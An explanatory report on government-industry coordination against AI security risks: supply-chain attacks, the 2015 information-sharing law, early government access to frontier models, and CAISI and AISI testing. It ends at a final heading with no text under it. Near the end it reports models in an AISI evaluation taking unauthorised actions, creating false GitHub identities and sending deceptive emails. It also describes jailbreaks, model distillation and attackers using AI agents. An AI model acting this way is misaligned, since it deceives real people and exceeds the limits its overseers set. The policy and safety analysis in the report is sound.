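# Government-industry coordination on security risks from AI models, data centres and software supply chains

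## The three kinds of system, the parties and the basic terms

Government-industry coordination on AI security is the joint effort of state agencies and private firms to protect three kinds of system from attack: AI models, the data centres that run them, and the software supply chains behind both. They share warnings about attackers, test powerful models before release, fix software flaws and respond together when an attack succeeds. Private firms own most of these systems, so governments have to work largely through the owners to protect them.

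An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and the software that runs it. Training sets the weights and is very expensive, but anyone who copies them can run the model. A data centre is a building full of networked computers, with the power and cooling they need. AI developers own some data centres and rent space in others. The software supply chain is the outside code, tools and services that a firm uses to build a piece of software. For routine jobs, such as reading a file format, programmers usually use ready-made components called libraries. Many libraries are open-source, which means that anyone may read, copy and change the code. Libraries often contain other libraries, so a firm can depend on code that nobody there has heard of.

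### How one flaw could reach all three

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small open-source library for reading compressed log files, the records that computers keep of their own activity. The library does not check the length given at the start of each file. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. A file with a false length makes the program write past the end of its allotted memory, and an attacker who chooses the file's contents carefully can get the computer to run their own commands.

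A software company has built this library into a product that data-centre operators use to monitor their servers. The product collects logs from thousands of servers. An attacker who gets one malformed file into this data takes over the monitoring system and, because such systems often hold passwords for the machines they monitor, many of the servers too. Some of the servers run a model that an AI developer hosts there for its customers. The attacker can now try to copy the model's weights, read what customers send, or change the model's answers by altering the software around it.

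The last parties are the model's customers. A hospital uses the model to summarise patient records. A bank lets it work as an agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and gives it the ability to change the bank's code. Anyone who controls the model's output can therefore use the bank's permissions.

An attacker would usually need several flaws to follow this route, because operators separate their networks, encrypt weights and limit what a monitoring tool can access. The harder problem is that no one along the route sees much of the attack. The volunteer gets, at best, a puzzling bug report. The software company may not know that the library is in its product. The operator sees odd traffic and the bank sees a code change that nobody requested, while an intelligence agency may have picked up foreign hackers discussing the library a month earlier.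 Repair is also divided among several parties, since the volunteer has to correct the library, the software company has to rebuild its product, and then every operator has to install the new version.

A real attack in March 2026 partly resembled the imagined one and reached a supplier of three leading AI developers. It involved LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. TechInformed reported that on 24 March, after someone took over a maintainer's account, two unauthorised versions appeared on the public index from which Python programmers download libraries. LiteLLM's developers thought the attack had probably begun in Trivy, a security scanner that they used in preparing their releases. The victims included Mercor, a start-up worth $10 billion that recruits experts to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it told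 Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to unconfirmed reports, the intruders obtained customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. Unlike in the imagined case, the attackers planted the harmful code, and what Mercor confirmed falls well short of a stolen model.

### AI as the attacker's tool, the defender's tool and the target

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for American policymakers, distinguishes between AI as a tool of attack, a tool of defence and a target, and acknowledges that these roles overlap. In the imagined case, for example, the hosted model is a target, but the attacker might have used a second model to find the library's flaw, and the bank might detect the intrusion with a third.

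The fullest recent official survey of the two uses of AI as a tool is *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. GAO staff reviewed the literature, interviewed officials, academics and firms, and held a meeting of experts over several days. The survey's main finding on attack is that AI extends the reach of familiar attacks more than it creates new kinds. AI produces convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords, and it makes attacks faster and more precise. GAO also describes an emerging trend of agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input.

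GAO's example from February 2026 is a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. The description fits a campaign that Amazon made public on 20 February and that Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* covers. GAO mentions "several devices", but Amazon counted more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in a little over five weeks. AI let a person of limited ability use well-known techniques on that scale, though ordinary precautions would have stopped much of the campaign.

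The June 2026 example involves more skill. An attacker used AI to build a malware laboratory, in which several agents tested malicious code against different security products. Much as a legitimate security team would, the agents looked for new techniques in published security research, matched them to standard catalogues of attack methods, tried them out in test environments and reported the results.

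Neither of GAO's examples describes an AI finding a flaw unknown to the software's maker, which specialists call a zero-day. A witness before the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June knew of only one confirmed case in which an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, or code that takes advantage of such a flaw. That count is a minimum, because an exploit does not usually show whether its author used AI.

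Defenders have used some form of AI for decades. GAO found that newer generative systems help them search source code for vulnerabilities, read through large volumes of network records and adjust their scans as new flaws are discovered. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The slow part of the work had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, telling the software's makers and getting repairs installed.

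That result bears on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term. Even before AI, an attacker needed only one way in, while a defender had to guard them all. AI now saves attackers more time than defenders. It shortens reconnaissance, the search for flaws and the writing of deceptive messages, but confirming alerts and installing repairs still require several teams to agree and to avoid breaking anything. Over the longer term, according to the consultation, continuous AI-driven defence could shift the advantage to defenders, given sustained investment. If this is right, much of the defender's disadvantage lies in coordination, and better models alone will not remove it. Several of GAO's experts likewise named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing among the key obstacles, along with cost, a shortage of skills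 and the new weaknesses that AI tools introduce. GAO and the National Academies both stress that there is no agreed way to measure how good a model is at attack or defence.

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body that six large AI developers support. In testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that the hacking skills of the 2026 models followed a trend already visible for about two years and should have surprised nobody. He still thought they could do harm, and he singled out the risk to small operators of critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, banking and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm a country. A rural water company was once hardly worth a skilled attacker's time, but automation makes such small targets more worthwhile.

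As targets of attack, models share the weaknesses of all software and have some of their own. An attacker can steal a model's weights or feed it deceptive text that causes it to misuse its permissions. Adversarial distillation requires no break-in. A rival sends a strong model huge numbers of questions, against the provider's terms, and trains another model on the answers. Meserole notes that the copy acquires abilities but not the safeguards.

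### Why government needs voluntary help

The firm that owns a private system is the first to see traces of an attack on it, if anyone does, and its engineers are the ones who can repair it. A government agency generally needs the owner's consent or a legal order to inspect the system. Governments have information that firms cannot easily get, because intelligence agencies secretly collect it on foreign attackers. Governments can also prosecute, impose sanctions and restrict exports, which companies cannot do.

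American policy in 2026 builds on this exchange. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators "in voluntary collaboration" and states that it does not impose mandatory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in such a scheme if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that sensitive details of models and threats would attract attackers once gathered in federal systems. Firms that do take part may face closer scrutiny of how they build and train their models.

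The relationship is not entirely voluntary either. The same analysts mention that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggest that Congress consider how such measures affect firms' compliance. Because the government may restrict a model, a developer that shows an agency what the model can do has reason to cooperate but also to be careful about what it volunteers.

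### What the parties have to coordinate

Coordination starts with sharing information, because each party holds only part of it. The usual channel in the United States is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which firms in one industry exchange threat information with each other and with government. The main statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which this report calls the 2015 information-sharing act. Many writers shorten it to CISA, but in this report CISA always means the federal agency with the same abbreviation.

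Government and industry now coordinate on access to models because a model that can find flaws is useful to whoever gets it first. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A covered frontier model is a frontier model that the National Security Agency designates under the executive order for its advanced cyber abilities. Trusted partners are organisations that receive a restricted model early, usually to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. The developer knows the model but may not know which power company or software maker most needs it.

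Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the product's maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a patch, or corrective update, before the flaw becomes public. Publishing too early shows attackers how to exploit the flaw, but users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it if the delay is too long. Users also need to know that they have the faulty component. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, would have shown the imagined data-centre operator that its monitoring product contained the log library. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, is meant to sort them and set priorities for repair.

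Emergency response is hardest to improvise because the parties' wishes conflict. In the imagined attack, the data-centre operator would want to disconnect the servers, while the AI developer might want them left running long enough to see what the intruder had taken. Investigators would want the evidence intact, and the bank would want to be told at once, perhaps before anyone was sure of the facts. The parties need to agree beforehand who calls whom and who decides.

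### The main public bodies

The descriptions of American roles below follow *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies and coordinates security guidance for 16 critical-infrastructure sectors |
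| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War, also called the Department of Defense | Gathers signals intelligence, helps secure classified and military networks, and designates covered frontier models |
| Treasury | US government department | Oversees the security of the financial sector and leads work on the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers |
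| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Britain, within the intelligence agency GCHQ | Advises organisations on cyber defence and helps them through serious incidents |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Britain, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models and researches their risks |
| ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity | European Union | Supports member states and EU institutions with expertise and helps them to cooperate |

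These bodies also work across borders. On 15 July 2026 CISA, the NSA and Britain's NCSC published best-practice guidance with their Dutch and Japanese counterparts. Inside Privacy linked the guidance to a wider official push for coordinated disclosure and safer software.

### The events of 2026

Much of the American system for coordination was set up between April and October 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the White House launched Gold Eagle in July (White House, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced the AI task force, officially the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its duties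 include reaching out to AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

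## Sharing threat information and the law that protects it

Organised sharing of threat information between American firms and their government dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. The directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) for their industries. Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and other industries followed.

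The flow of threat information to government was weak at first. In May 2000 a financial-sector sharing body learned of ILOVEYOU, a worm that spread by email, hours before federal agencies did, but it did not alert them directly. The worm later reached an estimated 10 per cent of the world's internet-connected devices, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS.

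### How one warning travels

In the imagined attack on the log library, the data-centre operator's engineers notice that the monitoring servers are sending data at night to an unfamiliar internet address, and they trace the problem to one malformed log file. Other operators could use that address and a digital fingerprint that lets a computer recognise the file. Specialists call such facts indicators.

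The engineers should extract these facts rather than send their full logs. Under the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), network logs shared in bulk may fall outside the law's protection, because most of their contents are unrelated to the threat. The operator then sends the indicators to its industry's ISAC. Staff there usually remove the victim's name, mark how widely members may share the warning, and distribute it. A second operator's security software checks its traffic for the address and blocks it.

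The operator or the ISAC can send a warning to the government by emailing CISA, filling in a web form or using Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that dates from 2016. AIS uses a standard format, so one machine can act on another's warning without anybody reading it. CISA's system checks and cleans each submission, sends it to every participant and automatically relays it to seven federal departments and offices. It withholds the sender's name from other participants unless the sender agrees to release it. Each of these transfers is legally a separate act of sharing, and each sender has to meet the law's conditions.

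Federal agencies also warn firms by adding their own indicators to AIS, some of them derived from classified operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The act requires agencies to share what they know promptly. Lawfare, a legal publication, says this duty makes sharing the government's default and ends case-by-case arguments over what intelligence a warning might reveal.

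### Why firms share too little

A warning mostly benefits firms other than the one that sends it. Suppose Bank A and Bank B each have a warning that would save the other $100,000. Sending a warning costs the sender $60,000, of which $20,000 is staff time and harm to its reputation and $40,000 is the expected cost of legal trouble. If both banks share, each ends up $40,000 better off. But each bank saves $60,000 by not sharing, whatever the other does, so neither shares and both forgo the $40,000.

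Suppose a new law removes the legal cost. Each bank would be $80,000 better off if both shared, but each could still save $20,000 by withholding its information while the other shared. Economists call this free riding, and legal protection does not remove the incentive to do it.

Repeated dealings can make sharing worthwhile. If two banks expect to exchange warnings many times, and each will cut the other off for good the first time it fails to share, a bank does better to share as long as the chance of a further exchange is at least the cost of sending a warning divided by the value of receiving one. That threshold is 60 per cent without the law and 20 per cent with it. Legal protection therefore helps most where firms deal with each other often and can exclude a partner that doesn't share. This is more true of a closed group of banks than of AIS, which sends each indicator to all participants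 whether or not they contribute.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn used a model in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) to show that sharing can let firms reach a given level of security for less money, but that without further incentives each firm is tempted to take its partners' information and withhold its own. Gal-Or and Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and the gains are larger in more competitive industries.

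Before 2015, a company that reported a weakness in its own systems risked revealing business secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust investigators and being sued by shareholders, according to CNAS.

### What the 2015 act protects

Congress passed the information-sharing act in December 2015 to remove these obstacles. Its central clause lets firms share two kinds of information "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (govinfo), but only to protect computer systems or the data in them.

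A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify an attacker's reconnaissance, a vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, the channel attackers use to control infected machines, or the harm done by an incident. An engineering company could describe the types of files that intruders stole, for instance, to warn others that hold similar ones.

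A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat, such as a firewall rule or a pattern that software uses to recognise a phishing campaign. The definition excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or breaks into somebody else's system without the owner's consent, so the act does not protect a victim that hacks its attacker.

How much protection a firm gets depends on where it sends the information. The table follows the guidance from the two departments.

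| Recipient | Shield from lawsuits over the sharing | Other protections |
|---|---|---|
| Another firm, or an ISAC | Yes | Exemption from federal antitrust law |
| CISA, through AIS, its web form or email | Yes | Exemption from freedom-of-information laws; limits on use by regulators; trade secrets and legal privilege stay intact |
| The firm's own federal regulator, about a threat | Yes | As for CISA |
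| Any other federal agency, such as the FBI | Only for follow-up on an indicator that the firm has already sent by a protected route | As for CISA |

The last row matters for AI because several of the agencies that now deal most closely with AI developers, including the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, are outside the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that sends an indicator directly to CAISI seems to get every protection except the one against lawsuits, and it would not gain that protection even if CAISI immediately forwarded the indicator to Homeland Security.

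Regulators may not use a shared indicator to take enforcement action against a firm's lawful activity, but they may draw on indicators when they write new security rules. Congress meant this exception to be narrow. The act also does not change existing duties to report incidents, so a firm that has shared an indicator may still have to file a formal report with the government.

In return for these protections, the firm must check each indicator before sharing it and remove any information that it knows at the time to be personal and not directly related to the threat. It may do this by hand or with software. In a phishing email, the sender's address and the malicious link can usually stay because they help others spot the attack. The names of the employees who received it usually have to be removed, though a job title may be worth keeping if, for example, the attackers are targeting finance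 directors.

Privacy was the main worry when Congress debated the bill. Ten years later, the inspectors general of seven departments and offices found no known harm to anyone's privacy or civil liberties from sharing in 2023 and 2024. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the agencies had received no notices about personal details that a sender should have removed. The inspectors general examined federal agencies, so their findings are weak evidence of what firms send each other.

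### Jailbreaks, copied models and flaws found by AI

Neither the act nor the guidance that Homeland Security updated in November 2025 mentions AI, according to CNAS. Firms have to work out for themselves how definitions from 2015 apply to AI.

The act most clearly covers a flaw that an AI finds in ordinary software. It defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone to defeat a security control. It doesn't matter who or what discovered the flaw, and one of the official examples of an indicator is a publisher sharing a flaw in its own software. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, treats the act as the starting point for companies that want to report flaws through the new Gold Eagle channel, but advises them to consult counsel if they are unsure that the act covers everything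 they will do there. Contract terms might protect anything the act does not cover.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, are harder to classify. Under the act, a cybersecurity threat must be an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. A prompt that makes a bank's AI agent hand over customer records fits this well. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent may be far more dangerous, but it does not obviously harm any computer system, so a developer that warned its rivals about it could not count on the act's protection. If a prompt makes a model write malware, the malware and the attackers' methods would qualify, and the prompt's wording might too if other firms need it to recognise the attack.

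Adversarial distillation, or copying a model through its answers, poses a different problem because the provider's own system sends those answers. The act excludes conduct that solely breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence. That exclusion may not cover business contracts, and a rival that uses stolen accounts or defeats technical limits has done more than break terms. But a company would still have to argue that thousands of permitted answers amount to an attack on the system's confidentiality, and a cautious company lawyer may not want to be the first to make that argument.

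Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add distillation, he told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The CNAS article, which Daniel co-wrote, proposes protecting the signs that help a provider recognise a distillation attempt, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction attempts. Experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

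### The record of automated sharing

Inspectors general have audited AIS every two years, so its record is unusually well documented. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures for federal and outside participants combined, and for the indicators and defensive measures they shared.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and measures shared |
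|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Individual members caused the largest swings in the number of indicators shared. In 2022 a federal participant that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one security platform, which joined that March and passes on data from its own customers. It accounted for 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the federal one. This is roughly the pattern to expect from the two-bank example in an open feed, where most members take data and very few contribute it. However, the auditors attributed much of the decline in membership to CISA's poor recruiting.

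Volume is also a poor measure of value, because an address that attackers abandoned last month counts as much as a warning of an attack in progress. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) called for better quality when the numbers were still rising, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress. For the 2025 audit, the inspectors asked 135 participants what they thought of the service. Only ten replied, all private organisations. They found AIS useful, but satisfied members were probably more likely to reply.

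AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. That is a high price for a feed that depends so heavily on one contributor. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close the service.

Some agencies that now lead on AI made little use of AIS. In 2023 and 2024, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not receive indicators through it, and the Commerce Department shared them only when it had to, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. The Treasury is now one of the managers of Gold Eagle, and the director of national intelligence heads the AI task force.

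None of this shows that the act itself has failed, because AIS is only one of the channels it protects. CNAS complains that critics have used the service's design flaws to attack the whole law. In the same article, CNAS credits the act with the growth of the ISACs and quotes a coalition of industry groups that found it had "meaningfully improved" the speed of response to large incidents. Those groups are interested parties, but their finding agrees with the theory, since members of an established ISAC such as the banks' deal with each other for years and soon notice who never contributes.

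CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that officials and large technology and security companies could plan for likely attacks and compare findings during an emergency, which an automated feed cannot do. An early test came that December with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library used by a vast number of programs. In January 2025 the collaborative published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which sets out what AI developers and users might voluntarily tell CISA about incidents and vulnerabilities. The collaborative's results are harder to audit than those of AIS, because counting indicators does not measure the quality of planning or the timeliness of a phone call.

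### Two lapses and a dispute about speech

Congress set the act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Firms could still share threat information, but the act no longer protected anything they newly shared. Information shared before the deadline kept its protection. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned that the uncertainty might discourage companies from sharing with each other as well as with the government.

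The bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived the act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). The act lapsed again for three days before Congress extended it to 30 September. A further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December, House members introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

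The harm from all this is uncertain. Before the first lapse ended, supporters of renewal predicted a collapse, and one legislative staffer estimated a likely loss of 80 to 90 per cent of threat information. In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. However, the staffer was guessing about a permanent expiry, while Daniel was describing a year in which the act was in force for all but about six weeks. Daniel thought the uncertainty over renewal might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. If so, the effect would fall heavily on AI developers, many of which are new to these arrangements.

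A long renewal has support in both parties. In September 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino introduced a bill that would extend the act for ten years with small changes for AI (WilmerHale, *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*, 2025), and the House Homeland Security Committee approved it unanimously. Senator Gary Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the act through fiscal 2035, one of which would also retroactively protect information that firms shared during the first lapse.

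Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked them. He will support a long extension only with an amendment against government pressure on social media companies. He told Roll Call the amendment would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech". Paul objects to the contacts that CISA, the agency, had with social media platforms under President Biden over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech.

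Peters accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency. The act's text partly supports Peters, because its definition of a threat excludes anything that the First Amendment protects, and a post about an election is not a cyber threat indicator. But even if the act is not at fault, its renewal is useful to Paul because many people want it, and he could attach an amendment that might not pass alone.

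On 1 November 2026, 35 industry groups led by the Business Roundtable asked Congress to include a ten-year extension of CISA 2015 in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI systems now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders can keep up only by sharing information quickly, and that their speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The letter, which Starks covered in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026), explains the urgency but does not address Paul's concern about speech. The administration's reply comes closer to addressing it, because although its cyber officials want an extension without changes, the administration has publicised its own efforts to end the work Paul objects to. Unlike a change of policy, an amendment would also bind later administrations.

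The ten-year extension is in the House version of the defence bill but not the Senate version. Paul is giving up the committee chair in any case. Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's plain ten-year extension, is likely to lead the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027.

### Sharing among AI developers

A model's developer is often the only party that can see an attacker misusing it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, with people supervising. CNAS points out that Anthropic's own monitoring caught the campaign. A group that loses its accounts at one developer can open new ones at another, so other developers need the warning as much as the government does.

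The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for such warnings. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities particular to the most advanced models. The Forum is small and its members meet often, which should encourage sharing. But some important developers are not members, including SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies behind the best freely downloadable models.

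The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for a government-led AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. In March 2026 CNAS was still discussing it as a proposal, one that needed years of steady planning while the law it would depend on kept expiring. In June Meserole, the Forum's director, urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because firms already trust them and building on them would be faster. Meserole has an interest in the Forum's own channel, but the history of AIS supports the argument, since a free and well-equipped system did not bring in contributors. It also supports Meserole's advice to share a few important signals rather than aim for volume.

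An AI-ISAC could still connect developers with organisations that use their models, such as hospitals and water companies. These organisations are not members of the Forum, which connects developers with each other.

Antitrust law limits what competing developers may discuss. The 2015 act exempts the exchange of threat indicators and defensive measures, as well as assistance in preventing or investigating a cyber threat. A warning about a hacking group therefore looks safe while the act is in force. The Forum's agreement covers more than this. News that a rival's unreleased model has become very good at some dangerous task is useful safety information, but it is commercially valuable and may be neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export-control law.

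An agreement to slow development would be even further from what the exemption covers. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of any meeting where rivals might discuss the pace of development, even though it does not concern the exchange of threat indicators.

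Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators gave such guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress wrote an antitrust exemption for such sharing into law the following year.

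## Early access to powerful AI models before release

Early access is meant to give defenders a new model before attackers have anything as good. This would let them act sooner than they can with threat sharing, which begins once somebody has seen an attack. Anthropic began offering early access on its own with Project Glasswing, and section 3 of Executive Order 14409 later set up a federal procedure for it.

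### What section 3 of the order provides

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers. The three agencies had to consult several White House offices and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

The test is a benchmark, a set of tasks on which testers score models. One task might be to find a flaw in an unfamiliar program and write code that exploits it. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

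Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software makers on 1 October. Under the text in the Federal Register, the developer can ask the government during development whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer may let officials use it from the start of September, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The developer and the government together choose the banks and software makers, known as trusted partners.

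The order's 30-day period ends when a model is released to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The government is therefore the first partner to get access. The order sets no minimum time between release to the other partners and public release, so it does not guarantee defenders outside government a head start.

The clause against mandatory licensing at the end of section 3 only prevents officials from citing that section as authority for a licensing scheme. Another part of the order preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

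### What became of the framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

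The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House still did not publish the framework, and the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It remained unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people whom officials briefed. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these people described a covered frontier model as a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms. The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run.

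During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would restrict a company's private use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals ignored. It would also make volunteering burdensome, because the company's engineers might lose up to a month's work with their best model.

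Officials asked for access to models as close to release as possible. Tests on a nearly finished model are more accurate, since later training can change what the model can do. But if testers find a serious problem in the last month before release, the developer has to either rush a fix or miss the launch date.

Little is publicly known about how developers have used the framework. Officials worked with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Both cases came before the framework was complete. The order does not require anyone to announce a designation or a review, so outsiders cannot tell which later models went through the process.

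In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement leaves the industry regulating itself.

### Testing by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute

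Government testing of models before release predates the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own with CAISI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk. NIST now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most people still know it as CAISI.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes how developers sometimes hand over a version with weaker safeguards. A model that refuses nearly every dangerous request can look harmless in a test, even if it would be very dangerous if someone got past its refusals. Testers therefore need to measure what the model can do and, separately, how hard its safeguards are to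 bypass.

CAISI has no statutory authority for this work and fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results. However, CAISI can test open-weight models without anybody's permission. It assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. By then anyone could download the weights, and they could not be recalled whatever the assessment found.

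Britain's AISI does similar work and helped to test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. In July 2026 it also showed that testing carries its own risks. During AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Among other things, the models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. AISI's comments, as reported by Nolan, imply that any government tester needs tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

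### Should an intelligence agency run the test?

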